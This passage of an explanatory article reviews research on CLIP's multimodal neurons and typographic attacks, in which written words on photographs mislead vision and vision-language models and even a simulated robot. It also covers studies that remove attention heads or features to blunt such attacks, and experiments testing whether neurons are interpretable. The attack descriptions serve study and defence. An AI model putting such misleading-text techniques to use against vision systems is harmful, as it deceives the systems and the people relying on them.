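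One of the examples also shows that a written word can raise the probabilities of related classes. Before the attack, the nine most likely classes for a photograph of a chihuahua were all dog breeds, with "Chihuahua" at 17.5%. With "pizza" written on the photograph eight times, "pizza" rose to 83.7%. If the words had raised only the pizza score, all the other probabilities would have shrunk by the same proportion, and "Chihuahua" would have fallen to about 2.9%. It fell to 1.5%, while "pretzel" rose to 2%, "broccoli" to 1.2% and "hot dog" to 0.6%. The word apparently made the image look more like food in general, which fits the comparison of CLIP's neurons with topics. The text may also have weakened the evidence for a dog by covering parts of the animal.

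### Text doesn't always win

Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried many variations on the attack soon after the CLIP study appeared. They concluded that CLIP tends to "read first, look later". The model classified an apple with the word "bee" on it as a bee, with more than 98% confidence. The word "beetle", which wasn't one of the classes in their test, also led it to choose "bee".

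Several of their examples don't fit the slogan. The word "bike" in small letters on a photograph of a Model T made CLIP less confident but didn't change its answer, while words in larger letters did. The words "meat loaf" changed the classification of an empty crossword puzzle, but had to be larger when other words were present. Changing "Granny" to "Grannie" in a label was enough to make CLIP's answer match the picture. In one case, black letters changed the classification but red letters did not.

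In these results, CLIP seems to add up the evidence for each class rather than always favour text. Larger and clearer words add more to the score of the class they suggest, and CLIP chooses that class if they add enough. That agrees with the weighted sums in Goh and colleagues' formula. But Noever and Noever reported individual examples without success rates, and some of the exceptions may be specific to one picture.

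Fort (2021), in *Pixels still beat text*, tested labels on a much larger set of images, CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs in ten categories such as deer and frogs. Fort added a sticker naming the correct category to every test image. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%, so its sensitivity to written labels can improve its accuracy as well as reduce it.

Yet tiny changes to the pixels could make CLIP misclassify an image that had the correct sticker. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter that adding a new sticker changed the answer back, and another round of pixel changes reversed it again. The most recent attack decided the result each time. Fort tried altering only the sticker, or everything except the sticker, but the results didn't point to a simple explanation.

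The labels would have helped someone predict the effect of the stickers, but not that of the pixel changes, which are too small for a person to notice and don't add any subject that a label could describe.

### What a successful prediction adds

Olah discussed the attacks in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded a few weeks after the study came out. He thought some people were overestimating them as a safety concern, and he wouldn't have been surprised by a fairly easy solution. Still, he could imagine situations in which someone should hesitate to use a model that is so easy to fool. He valued the attacks mainly as a test of the research. People who study neural networks can convince themselves that they understand something when they don't, and they can check by turning their interpretation into a concrete prediction about the model's behaviour.

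The attacks pass this test best when they depend on what a particular neuron responds to, as with "meow" and the dollar signs. The apple is less convincing because anyone who knew that CLIP can read could predict the same result without the neuron labels.

Olah's argument is mainly about whether the whole model takes less work to explain. A researcher who looked at a few neurons could predict a surprising behaviour across hundreds of images without tracing every weight. But this is only one kind of behaviour, and the prediction was more about the direction of the effect than its size. The labels gave reason to expect that dollar signs would favour "piggy bank", but not that they would succeed 36.4% of the time or that the word "trash" would succeed 95.4% of the time.

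The attacks also don't show that the neurons caused the errors, because text affects many parts of the network. Researchers later measured the vulnerability more widely and removed or altered components that process text. In 2021 Olah knew of cases where researchers had used interpretability to catch something worrying, but none where they had then used it to improve a model.

### A thing and its name

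OpenAI discussed the attacks under the heading "Fallacies of abstraction" and described CLIP's ability to connect literal and symbolic forms as a possible "double-edged sword". A neuron that responds to both an object and its written name represents a more abstract concept than one that responds only to the object, but its activation alone doesn't show which of the two is in the picture. If a classifier relies on that neuron, the written name can make it give the object's label even when the object is absent.

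Goh and colleagues compared this weakness with the Stroop effect. In a Stroop test, people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring what the word says. They are slower and make more mistakes when the two conflict, as when the word "green" appears in red ink. The researchers gave CLIP images like these and used zero-shot classification to complete the caption "my favorite word, written in the color" with a colour name. CLIP can't take longer over a difficult image, and its error rate was very high. We would expect such errors from the label of the yellow neuron, which responds to both the colour and the written word "yellow".

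In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah objected to the idea that CLIP had mistaken the apple for an iPod. He argued that CLIP might "know" that the picture showed an apple with a piece of paper labelled "iPod", but be unable to give that answer because the test only allowed it to choose one ImageNet class. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the problem had "already been solved", since better captions made the attacks much less effective. He also thought CLIP deserved credit for reading the text. Shah accepted these demonstrations as evidence that CLIP did know the difference.

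Better captions can show that the information is somewhere in the model's output, but they don't make the attack harmless. They reduce errors without eliminating them, and a caption that mentions the misleading note helps only if the user already expects one. Wording also can't explain the automated results in the table, because a linear probe classifies images without captions. In the Stroop test, the caption referred specifically to the colour of the writing, and CLIP still made many mistakes. Shah is still right about the more limited point that a wrong classification doesn't show that the model has lost the information about the apple. In the invented poodle example, the dog neuron's value didn't change.

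Whether CLIP's response to text is a mistake depends partly on the task. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) attributes typographic attacks to training captions that repeat the words visible in an image instead of describing what it shows. Relying heavily on those words helps CLIP match images with captions but causes errors when someone uses the model to identify objects.

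Abstract neurons don't have to cause this confusion. A single neuron in the human brain can respond to both Halle Berry and her written name, yet people don't mistake the name for the actress, so other parts of the brain must distinguish them. CLIP's weakness may therefore come more from how its classification uses multimodal neurons than from having them.

An abstract concept in CLIP can cover both a thing and its name. Such concepts are familiar to people, as Olah's prediction would suggest, but they can be less reliable guides to what is in a photograph, because the written name alone can activate the neuron. InceptionV1's person detector is less abstract than CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, but writing "person" on a piece of paper does not activate it.

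## Experiments that remove or alter parts of CLIP

Neuron labels and linear probes don't show what CLIP uses to classify an image. A label describes what tends to be in the image when the neuron's value is high, and a probe can recover a written word from CLIP's activations even if CLIP doesn't use that word. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change a component and see what happens to the output. Goh and colleagues did a little of this in 2021, when they raised the values of single neurons on a blank image. Their typographic attacks changed the photograph but not the network, so they couldn't show which components carried the misleading word to the output.

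Interventions can also mislead. A component may look unimportant when it is removed because other components compensate for it. Removing a component can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to what the component normally does. A selective effect is more convincing. If removing a component makes written words less influential but CLIP still recognises ordinary photographs as well as before, general damage is unlikely to be the cause.

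Most later experiments use CLIP's transformer versions, not the convolutional ones that Goh and colleagues studied. A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. It also adds an extra class token, which collects information from the patches layer by layer. CLIP compares the final version of this token with a caption. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes each token separately.

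### Where the written word appears

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that make five OpenCLIP models vulnerable to typographic attacks. OpenCLIP is an open-source project that trains CLIP-style models on public data. The five models range from the 12-layer ViT-B to ViT-bigG, which has more than a billion parameters.

The team took photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. At every layer they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer, while the word probe's was low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the network and ended above 99%. This happened at all five model sizes.

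When the researchers probed the class token before and after each step within a layer, accuracy tended to rise after the attention heads and fall after the block of neurons, so they searched for the mechanism among the heads. Information about the words reaches the class token abruptly, but the words may already have been recognisable several layers earlier in the patches' tokens, which the researchers did not probe.

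### Choosing which heads to remove

To find heads that concentrate on text, Hufe and colleagues added words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little text. Because they knew which patches contained the words, they could give each head a typographic attention score:

T = Σₓ [ Σₜ 1(t) Aₜ(x) / Σₜ Aₜ(x) ]

where x is an image, t is a patch, Aₜ(x) is the weight that the head gives the patch when it updates the class token, and 1(t) is 1 for patches with text and 0 for the rest. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on the class token itself, 30% on patches with text and 10% on other patches. Its share for that image is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. The score adds up these shares over all the images.

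In ViT-B, only a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of them were in the second half of the network, and the word probe began to improve steeply only after the first of them.

A high score only shows where a head's attention goes, so the researchers used the scores just to decide the order in which to test the heads. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they removed each one by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, leaving its contributions to the patches unchanged. They kept a head out if removing it improved accuracy on images with added words, and otherwise put it back. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point, or when removing ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

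| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy with added words, before | After | Share of lost accuracy recovered | Share of word-reading accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 73% | 45% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 73% | 54% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 72% | 81% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 60% | 79% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 72% | 73% |

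The selected heads made up at most 10.1% of all heads. The published totals assume 12 heads per layer at every model size, but the four larger models normally have 16, which would make their shares smaller. Accuracy on images with added words rose by 17 to 22 points, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images fell by less than one point in four models and rose slightly in ViT-B.

The team selected heads for their effect on images with printed class names, so a gain on similar images is partly a result of the selection. But the models also improved by 9 to 31 points on three collections of attack images that the team had not used to select heads, mostly photographs with handwritten notes. The largest drop on other ordinary photographs was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on types of aircraft.

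### Turning the effect up and down

After setting heads to zero, Hufe and colleagues tried a more gradual change. In the selected heads, they fixed the weight on the class token at a value α and rescaled the weights on the patches to add up to 1 − α. If a head originally gives 0.2 to the class token and 0.6 and 0.2 to two patches, then α = 0.6 changes the weights to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patches keep their weights relative to each other but contribute less to the head's output.

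Raising α made the written label less likely and the true label more likely, while lowering it strengthened the attack. This is better evidence of causation than removal alone, because adjusting the same heads can strengthen or weaken the error, and the effect varies with the size of the change.

One head in ViT-B seems to make a similar adjustment without any intervention. Head 5 in layer 6, which has the model's highest typographic score, puts more weight on the patches when the image contains text. Given one image with an added word and one without, this weight is higher for the first about 89% of the time. Some of the original photographs also produced high values, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright notices in them, so the head also responds to text that was not added for the experiment.

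Removing the heads makes CLIP worse at reading in general. When the models had to match pictures of words to a list, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points. A simpler defence, software that finds text in an image and blurs it, gave higher accuracy on images with added words than removing the heads did, at all five sizes. Someone who only wants to stop the attacks on ordinary photographs may not need to know which heads cause them, although blurring means processing every image again.

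### Is the mechanism clearer in larger models?

The pattern in the probes is much the same at every size, and a few dozen heads account for most of the lost accuracy even in the largest model. The search that worked on ViT-B also worked on a model many times larger, which suggests that larger networks aren't too complicated to study. That doesn't make the larger model clearer, though. For about the same share of lost accuracy, ViT-B needed eight removals and the other models needed between 24 and 29.

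The reading test is some evidence against the larger models being more interpretable. With the selected heads removed, ViT-B kept 45% of its original accuracy at matching pictures of words to a short list, ViT-L kept 54%, and the three largest models kept 73% to 81%. The selected heads therefore explain less of the largest models' ability to read, and text probably reaches the class token by other routes as well. The stopping rule could also have produced this difference, because the search ends when ordinary accuracy drops by a point and may have ended before it reached all the heads that carry text.

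Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, searched the same five sizes by another method. For each head they drew random directions in the space of its output, on the assumption that some would roughly line up with a concept the head represents. They then calculated how much each patch pushed the output in that direction:

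attribution = A (V − F)

Here A is the head's weight on the patch, V is how strongly the patch points in the chosen direction, and F is the weighted average of V over all tokens. A patch scores highly if the head gives it a large weight and it points in that direction more strongly than average. Heads whose positive attributions fell mainly on text counted as text-reading heads. The method needs no class labels or training and took under a minute per model.

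Liu and colleagues agree with the earlier study on the main points. A small number of late attention heads pass written words to the class token, and blocking them helps at every model size. Blocking them raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points on photographs that the researchers had edited to include misleading neon signs, billboards and similar text, and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than a point.

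The two teams did not always block the same heads. Liu and colleagues searched only the last 20% of layers, which excludes the top-scoring head that the earlier study found halfway through ViT-B. Yet the gain for ViT-B on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 attack images, was 12.4 points, compared with 12.0 in the earlier study. Information about a word apparently passes through several stages, and blocking it at any one of them can be enough to stop the attack. So a set of heads whose removal stops the attack may not be the whole mechanism, or the only set that would work.

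The number of heads counted as text-reading in ViT-H depends on the threshold. A strict threshold selected four heads and raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5%. The default selected 15 and raised it to 76.3%, and a loose one selected 24 and raised it to 75.9%. Four heads gave more than half of the improvement, and the nine that only the loose threshold included did not raise accuracy further.

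Liu and colleagues also found that heads that focus on text are spread fairly evenly through the second half of ViT-B, while the larger ViT-H has almost none between layers 22 and 26. This could mean that the larger model separates its processing into more distinct stages, but two models are too few to establish a trend. They also divide images into patches of different sizes, so the difference may not be due to model size.

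### Larger models are not reliably harder to mislead

Even if the mechanism is no clearer in larger models, they might rely on it less. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 99 CLIP-style models. It used 1,162 photographs, each showing an everyday object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and a copy of each photograph with the note blank. The model must choose between the object's name and the word on the note, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

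The written words lowered accuracy by 26 points on average. Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a model's size and its drop in accuracy. Six transformers trained on the same public dataset, LAION-2B, allow a closer comparison. They are listed here from smallest to largest, and the number in each name is the width of a patch in pixels.

| Model | Accuracy with misleading notes |
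|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 74.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 62.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | 63.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | 61.9% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 70.9% |

One of the two smallest models did best and the largest came second. Patch size partly explains this, because models with smaller patches were generally easier to mislead, perhaps because small patches make handwriting easier to read. Among the four models with 14-pixel patches, three scored almost the same and the largest did clearly better.

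OpenAI's convolutional models, in which Goh and colleagues found the multimodal neurons, did much worse. All five chose the right object at least 97% of the time when the notes were blank, but with words on the notes, accuracy fell to 36.6% for RN50, 40.1% for RN101, 32.9% for RN50x4, 37.1% for RN50x16 and 32.0% for RN50x64. These scores are below chance, so the models usually chose the object named on the note. RN50x64 did no better than RN50, despite using 64 times as much computation.

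Training data made a much larger difference. The OpenCLIP team trained ViT-B/16 models in the same way on ten different collections, and their scores ranged from 68% to 92%. More data didn't always help. A ViT-B/32 trained on 128 million examples from the DataComp collection scored about 90% whether or not the notes had words on them. One trained on 13 billion examples scored 98.9% without words and 79.3% with them. The first model probably resisted the attack because it had hardly learned to read. Models of this kind can become easier to mislead as they get stronger, so resistance to typographic attacks is a poor measure of how crisp a model's concepts are.

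Size does seem to help in systems that attach a language model to CLIP and answer questions about images. Three versions of one such system, LLaVA, use the same vision encoder from OpenAI, which scored 33.9% on its own. LLaVA scored about 58% with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 84.9% with one of 34 billion. The language models may differ in more than size, but since the vision encoder is the same, its output must contain enough information to distinguish most of the objects from the words. This supports Shah's point that a wrong answer from CLIP doesn't show that it has lost the information. When Westerhoff and colleagues added a warning about typographic attacks to the question, these systems were about as vulnerable as before, so better wording helped less than Gwern Branwen's demonstrations might suggest.

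Typographic attacks also work outside image classification. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) showed that misleading labels could make a simulated household robot pick up the wrong object, and noted that existing defences reduce such errors but do not eliminate them.

### What neurons do in CLIP's transformers

If a few attention heads explain typographic attacks, single neurons may seem less important than they did in 2021. Transformers also have neurons, but their effects are hard to measure. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that a neuron's direct effect on CLIP's output is negligible. Removing a neuron also reveals little, because other neurons encode the same concept and compensate for its loss.

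They therefore measured the route from a neuron through the later attention heads to the output, which they call its second-order effect. For an image I, it is

φ(I) = Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ(I) aᵢʰ(I) · P Wʰ w

where pᵢ(I) is the neuron's value at position i and aᵢʰ(I) is the weight that a later head h gives to that position. The rest is the same for every image: w is the list of numbers that the neuron adds to a token, Wʰ is the head's transformation of that list, and P converts the result into the form that CLIP compares with captions. The formula leaves out any influence the neuron has on where the heads direct their attention.

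In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the researchers replaced these effects with their averages for all the neurons in a layer at once. Layers 8 to 10 of 12 mattered most. Doing this in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the neurons' values and let the later layers respond, accuracy was 52.3%. The gap suggests how much other components can mask the effect of simply removing something.

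Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and that a single direction was enough to describe what it added to the output. When they matched these directions with text, they found that many neurons combined unrelated concepts. One neuron was associated with yachts, convertibles, pinstriped suits and the folds of a bullmastiff's neck. They needed 128 descriptions per neuron to approach the model's original accuracy. A neuron can therefore lack a simple label even if it significantly affects few images and always pushes the output in the same direction.

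The team used these combinations to predict errors, much as Goh and colleagues had used the finance neuron. They looked for words that shared neurons with a wrong class, asked a language model to write scenes containing those words and the right object, and generated images from the descriptions. For one pair of classes, dogs and deer, about 23% of the images fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3% when the team used random neurons. For the other four pairs, only 5% to 8% did. The neurons' meanings therefore predicted some errors, but were far from reliable.

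These results are compatible with the 2021 estimate that 76% of CLIP's neurons were interpretable, which came from people looking at each neuron's strongest responses in convolutional models. Gandelsman and colleagues studied transformers and measured what neurons contribute to the output. Their comparison across sizes doesn't support the idea that larger models are more interpretable, since the neurons' effects in a ViT-L/14 were smaller and spread over more layers. But that model also had different training data, so size may not be the reason.

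In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), an earlier experiment, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues connected an image encoder to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. They trained one layer to make the connection and left GPT-J unchanged. They found multimodal neurons inside GPT-J that turned information about an image into related words, and switching these neurons off changed the system's captions. These neurons have a different function from CLIP's multimodal neurons, which respond to pictures of words.

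### Neurons or learned features

Sparse autoencoders learn to pick features out of a network's activations, which gives researchers another unit to study. Researchers first used them widely on language models. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained them on ViT-B/32 to turn the 768 numbers in each token into a list of 49,152 possible features.

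To test what a feature does, researchers set it to a very high value and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Raising one feature moved almost all the probability to "dragon". Of the 12,000 features they tested in the last layer, 1,322 had a strong and concentrated effect, and about 100 of them moved all the probability to a single word. Many of the rest had little effect or had an effect spread over hundreds of words.

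In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features gave access to about 550 words and the neurons to about 50. But the sample contained 64 times as many features as neurons, so each neuron gave access to more words on average. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that a similar proportion of both was steerable and that the features' advantage comes from there being more of them. Their "neurons" also appear to be the 768 numbers passed between layers. The network never sets these numbers to zero individually, so there is less reason to expect each to have its own meaning than there is for the convolutional neurons of 2021.

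Joseph and colleagues used the features to defend CLIP against typographic attacks. They suppressed 495 features, about 1% of the list, that were associated with added text. Accuracy on three sets of attack images rose by 4 to 25 points, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Defence-Prefix, a rival method that trains an extra token for the caption, did better on two of the three sets. Since so many features were involved, "written text" doesn't seem to be a single feature in this list, just as it isn't a single attention head.

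*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests more directly whether a unit has a single theme. It scores each unit by using a separate vision model to measure the similarity of every pair of images in a large collection, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. When people saw the images that most strongly activated each of two units and chose the more uniform set, their choice matched the scores 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the scores were far apart.

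In a ViT-L/14, the best of the original units scored 0.01, while the best learned features scored between 0.57 and 1. Even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had units, about 90% of its features scored higher than the originals, so the improvement here doesn't come only from having more features. But the original units are again the numbers passed between layers, which are rarely zero. An average image gets a middling value on such a unit and counts towards its score, so the score would be low even if the images with the strongest responses shared a clear theme.

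Lengthening the list of features improved the scores only until the list reached four times the original number of units. Beyond that, the number of high-scoring features kept growing, but their share fell because the number of unclear features grew faster.

It is still unclear whether the neuron is the right unit for interpreting CLIP. An attention head was a better unit for explaining how written words reach the output, and learned features are easier to label than the raw numbers in a token. But Goh and colleagues studied a different kind of neuron, in a convolutional layer. A fair comparison would require training an autoencoder on that same layer and having people judge its features and the neurons without knowing which were which. When Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features in language models, the neurons did well.

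Autoencoders also give little sign that larger CLIP models are easier to control. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that adjusting features improved classification in ViT-L/14 on all three datasets tested, but by less than in the smaller ViT-B/16. It attributes this difference to the larger model being more accurate to begin with, which left less room to improve. The smaller gain therefore doesn't mean that the larger model's features were less clear.

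## Experiments in which people predict what a neuron responds to

Goh and colleagues decided for themselves whether a CLIP neuron was interpretable. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel set a stricter test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), asking outsiders to predict how a neuron would respond to new images. They compared nine vision models, including two CLIP models, and did not find that neurons were easier to predict in larger models or in models trained on more data.

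There were reasons to expect that larger models and models trained on more data would be easier to interpret. Models trained on more data make decisions that are more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features people would recognise. A larger model also has more units, so fewer of its features should have to share a unit.

### How a trial works

A participant sees two blocks of nine reference images. The images in one block strongly activate a particular neuron, and those in the other produce its lowest activations. Between the blocks are two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one that better matches the strongly activating block. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

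Suppose the strongly activating images show a zebra, a deckchair and other striped things, while the opposite block shows plain walls and empty skies. If the new photographs show a striped awning and a foggy field, the awning is the obvious choice. The participant doesn't have to name the pattern or know what a neuron is.

To build the trials, the researchers ranked ImageNet's training photographs by how strongly each one activated the neuron. They drew the strongly activating reference photographs from the top 180 and the new photographs from the next 20, and did the same at the bottom of the ranking. In a second version of the experiment, feature visualizations replaced the reference photographs. Three people answered each of ten trials per neuron, so a neuron's score is the share of 30 answers that were correct. This score is imprecise for any one neuron (the standard error is about 7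 points at 80% correct), but the average over a whole model is much more precise.

### The nine models

The smallest model was InceptionV1, which the study calls GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters. The largest was ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Some of the models in between allow closer comparisons. WideResNet-50 is a wider version of ResNet-50, and another ResNet-50 was trained to resist tiny malicious changes to the pixels. The study also included two versions each of ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B, one trained on ImageNet and the other a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images.

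For each model, the researchers picked each of 84 units by choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it. This kept the later layers of convolutional networks, which usually have the most units, from dominating the sample. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, until 63 people per model had passed checks for attention and speed. Each person did 40 real trials. The study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed every check.

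### No model did better than InceptionV1

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and people did worse on ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B than on InceptionV1. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models were no easier to predict. Feature visualizations helped people less than photographs did for every model tested with them, and people's scores with them seemed to be lower for more accurate models.

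A small benefit from scale could have escaped notice. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect a gap of 10 percentage points between two models, the smallest they considered practically relevant. In their pilot, the scores of individual neurons had a standard deviation of 15 points. With 84 neurons per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is then

√(0.15² / 84 + 0.15² / 84) ≈ 0.023

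so a 95% interval extends about 4.5 points either way. The study could have missed an improvement of 2 or 3 points, but probably not one of 10. Because each neuron got a graded score, 84 per model were enough, instead of the 320 or so needed when judges only sort neurons into clear and unclear.

### Less extreme photographs

A score of 80% is less impressive than it sounds because the new photographs ranked between 181st and 200th out of 1.28 million. The researchers repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Photographs at the 99th percentile rank roughly 12,800th, so they still activated the neuron more than almost all others did.

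Even at the 99th percentile, people did much worse than at the extremes. With feature visualizations as references, they did little better than chance on the harder trials. Neurons that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy on these trials, so researchers can't use the easy test to find neurons whose ordinary responses are clear.

One objection is that the harder test may be unfair, because a neuron's medium responses could reflect a different kind of behaviour from the one in the references. Zimmermann and colleagues replied that the activations of 15 InceptionV1 neurons formed a single smooth hump, with no separate peak for strong responses. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because CLIP's "Ghana" neuron responds to different subjects at strong and medium activations, and such a change need not leave a gap in a neuron's activations. But a test that catches such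 changes is useful, since anyone who wants to predict the model's behaviour has to know about them.

### One design, two kinds of training

The comparison closest to the 2021 study is between the two versions of ResNet-50. Their average scores hardly differ, but the scores change differently from early layers to late ones. The researchers measured this change with a rank correlation, which would be 1 if every layer scored higher than the one before and 0 if depth made no difference.

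| Model | Correlation between depth and score |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B | **0.64** |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | **0.39** |
| InceptionV1 | 0.28 |
| ViT-B | 0.26 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.09 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.09 |
| WideResNet-50 | −0.16 |

Only the two CLIP models had a statistically significant correlation. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that training on very large datasets might make later layers more interpretable and early ones less so. Such a change could leave a network's average score the same. In an invented example, a network that scores 70% in its early half and 90% in its late half has the same average as one that scores 80% throughout.

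This is the study's most encouraging result for anyone who hoped CLIP's neurons would be clearer, because Goh and colleagues found the multimodal neurons in the last convolutional layer. But a rank correlation shows the direction of a trend, not its size. ResNet-50 has about 50 convolutional layers, and most are followed by a normalization layer that was also eligible, so the 84 units average less than one per layer. The last layer may have contributed one unit or none. The two versions also differ in the kind of images and the training task, as well as the amount of data, so captions could be responsible instead of scale.

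### How strongly the result counts against the prediction

According to Olah's graph, interpretability should have kept rising after InceptionV1 unless the newer models had already passed the peak. The experiment found no such rise. This is better evidence than a researcher's impression because the participants had no stake in the result, but people who think CLIP is more interpretable can still respond to it in several ways.

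The 80% is the share of correct answers across all layers, so it cannot be compared with the 76% of neurons that Goh and colleagues judged interpretable in a sample of 50 from one CLIP layer. If people were always right about clear neurons and guessed about the rest, 80% correct answers would mean that 60% of the neurons were clear.

The choice of photographs is a bigger problem, because ImageNet contains relatively few of the public figures, logos and written words that CLIP's neurons respond to. The ImageNet photographs that most activate a Trump neuron might show men in suits at lecterns, and participants could match those correctly without discovering the neuron's main subject. Or the photographs might have so little in common that a neuron with a clear subject would seem to have none. Using the same ImageNet photographs for all nine models favors the models trained on them.

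Neurons also score higher in these trials when the images that activate them most strongly look alike. A neuron for fur is easy to predict for this reason. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron is harder, although someone who knows the stories will see the connection. The experiment therefore tests whether a neuron responds to one consistent thing more than whether that thing is abstract, so a model's neurons could become more abstract without raising its score.

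Zimmermann and colleagues answered some other objections themselves. They acknowledged that the experiment assumes each feature has its own unit. They argued that studying single units can't be entirely misguided, because people did much better than chance, but accepted that this doesn't rule out features being arranged in other ways. They answered the suggestion that a different test might give different results by saying that theirs closely resembles what interpretability researchers do in practice.

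They also had not tested the largest vision model of the time, a transformer with 22 billion parameters, because its developers had not released it. Judging by the trend in their nine models, they thought testing more models was unlikely to change the results drastically. That is a long extrapolation, because their models span a 13-fold range of sizes and the untested one is about 250 times larger than the largest of them.

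### Choosing by elimination

A participant can also solve a trial without understanding the neuron. If the weakly activating reference photographs show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, the participant can pick the other one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how much this helps. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the neuron's ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates it.

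People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. In the 2023 experiment, the figures were 83% and 80%. Subtracting the new baselines from those figures leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order.

The reversal depends on how we make the correction. A common alternative divides the gain by the room left above the baseline:

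| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score without useful strong references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain | 23 points | 26 points |
| Gain as a share of the room left | 58% | 57% |

The two models tie on this measure. The control experiment therefore shows that a gap of a few points in the original ranking means little, but it doesn't show that the newer design is clearer. Colin and colleagues ran the control on only these two models. If elimination is easier for some CLIP layers than for others, the test could also account for part of the trend with depth.

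### An automated judge for 835 models

The 2023 experiment cost around $12,000, and testing every unit of InceptionV1 alone would have cost about $25,000. The researchers released their data so that others could develop a cheaper substitute. Klindt and coauthors developed the best-known one, which replaces the human participants with a measure of how similar two images look. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had described an earlier measure of this kind, which agreed with people best on the early layers of a ResNet-50.

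Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, kept the trials but used DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers had adjusted to match human judgements. The probability that the automated judge picks the right photograph is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)))

Here Δ₊ is the strongly activating photograph's average similarity to the strong references minus its average similarity to the weak ones. Δ₋ is the same difference for the weakly activating photograph, and α sets how strongly these differences affect the probability. With invented values of 0.30 for Δ₊, −0.05 for Δ₋ and 6 for α, the probability is 89%. A unit's score is the average over 20 trials.

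The scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human results across the 2023 study's models and conditions. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human answers allowed. The team also used the scores to choose 42 units predicted to be easy and 42 predicted to be hard in each of two models, before any person had seen them. New participants did much better on the units predicted to be easy.

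The automated judge scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, giving average scores between about 0.80 and 0.91. InceptionV1 scored highest. Among the nine original models, CLIP's ResNet-50 and the ordinary ResNet-50 ranked next to each other, just behind it. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. This is hard to reconcile with a general rise in clarity as models get stronger, but it doesn't prove that accuracy makes units less clear, because nearly all 835 models come from one public software library and differ in many ways.

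In every model, people predicted what the best units responded to with about 95% accuracy. The models differed mainly in their worst units. Some had a cluster of units that people predicted only slightly better than chance, and that cluster matters more to an auditor than the average score.

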